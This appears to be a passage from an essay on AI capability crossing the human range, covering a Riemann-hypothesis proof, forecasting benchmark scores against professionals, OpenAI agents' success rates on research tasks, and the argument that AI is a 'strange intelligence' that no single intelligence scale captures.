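Alexander once illustrated a sudden crossing with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and proves the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. The real proof came two to two and a half years after the models that Yudkowsky places at the village idiot's level. Those models were already much better at mathematics than the least able people, so AI must have entered the human range in mathematics somewhat earlier. Even so, the crossing took a few years, perhaps a tenth as long as in chess.

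The proof puts AI at the top of the human range in mathematics, but doesn't by itself show that AI is far above it. Months earlier, Alessandro Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If it holds up, one person did the same thing at about the same time. The 706 results are better evidence of superhuman ability, because no person could produce that many.

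Forecasting real events is a useful contrast, since a model can't check its answer until the event happens. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
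|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap in just over a year. But the gap had more than doubled between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, even though models were improving, so these scores probably also reflect which questions came up and who answered them. The samples are fairly small. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer difference is far too small to show which team was better, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

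A second comparison shows a similar crossing. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. By October 2025, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports, language models were ahead of the typical member of the public, but the best had a score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the gap had probably closed. Models therefore took at least nine months to get from average to expert, plus however long they had already been ahead of the public.

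That surprised even people who followed the subject closely. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) extrapolated the trend in July and expected parity in about six months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged language models close to the best forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete with them.

Results are much more uneven in the work of AI research itself. OpenAI estimated how often its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by how long a person would need:

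| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success in October also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of this spread may arise because some types of work are harder for people too. But people who can write such code usually succeed at a task of a few hours, so at 25% the agents were still well below a competent professional. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this pattern a "jagged frontier".

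Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams thinks the proof might be a sign that superintelligence is near. He also thinks the ability might not extend much beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, in which case models that can prove great theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Strange intelligence

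If AI can be better than the best people at one task and worse than ordinary people at another, it may make no sense to ask when it crosses the human range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weigh them against each other.

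A small invented example shows the problem. Two minds take tests in mathematics and in running a household:

| | Mathematics | Household | Average, equal weights | Average, household counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Mind B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |

Mind A is more intelligent by one average and less intelligent by the other. Anyone can choose weights that favour the abilities they value, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people usually favour human abilities. We rarely consider ourselves less intelligent because we can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

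Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that people don't. An image-recognition program may identify thousands of objects correctly and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They reject the common criticism that such errors prove the program understands nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, they argue, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments suggesting that some of the programs' odd errors are consistent responses to real features of the image that people can't see.

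So we can't infer much about a system's other abilities from one absurd mistake or one brilliant result. A model's score on an IQ test is weak evidence of how well it would manage a shop, even if the same score would be fairly good evidence about a person. Likewise, we can't use the Riemann proof to place AI beside Einstein on Yudkowsky's line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever surpass people at virtually everything, and they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI and people have different designs.

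The best reply is that a line can be useful without being perfect. The choice of weights matters only when each mind is ahead at something. If Mind A raised its household score to 70, it would beat Mind B with any weights. Many goals also depend on the same few skills, such as planning, learning and remembering, so a system that improves at these should improve at many tasks together. AI researchers find single scores helpful. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one scale of capability, and OpenAI tracks a single index alongside its results for separate tasks.

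This reply works better for comparing AI models with each other than for comparing them with people or mice. Leading models have similar designs and training methods, so they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, and benchmarks mostly test work that a model can do on a computer. Models and people are each still better at some things, so a comparison between them still depends on how much weight each ability is given.

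Which tasks matter depends on the question. An AI can replace a research team only when it can do the parts of the team's work that are hardest for it, and at OpenAI in October 2026 it still failed at those three times out of four. But an AI could be dangerous much sooner, because a system that is good enough at breaking into computer networks can do harm even if it is bad at unrelated tasks.
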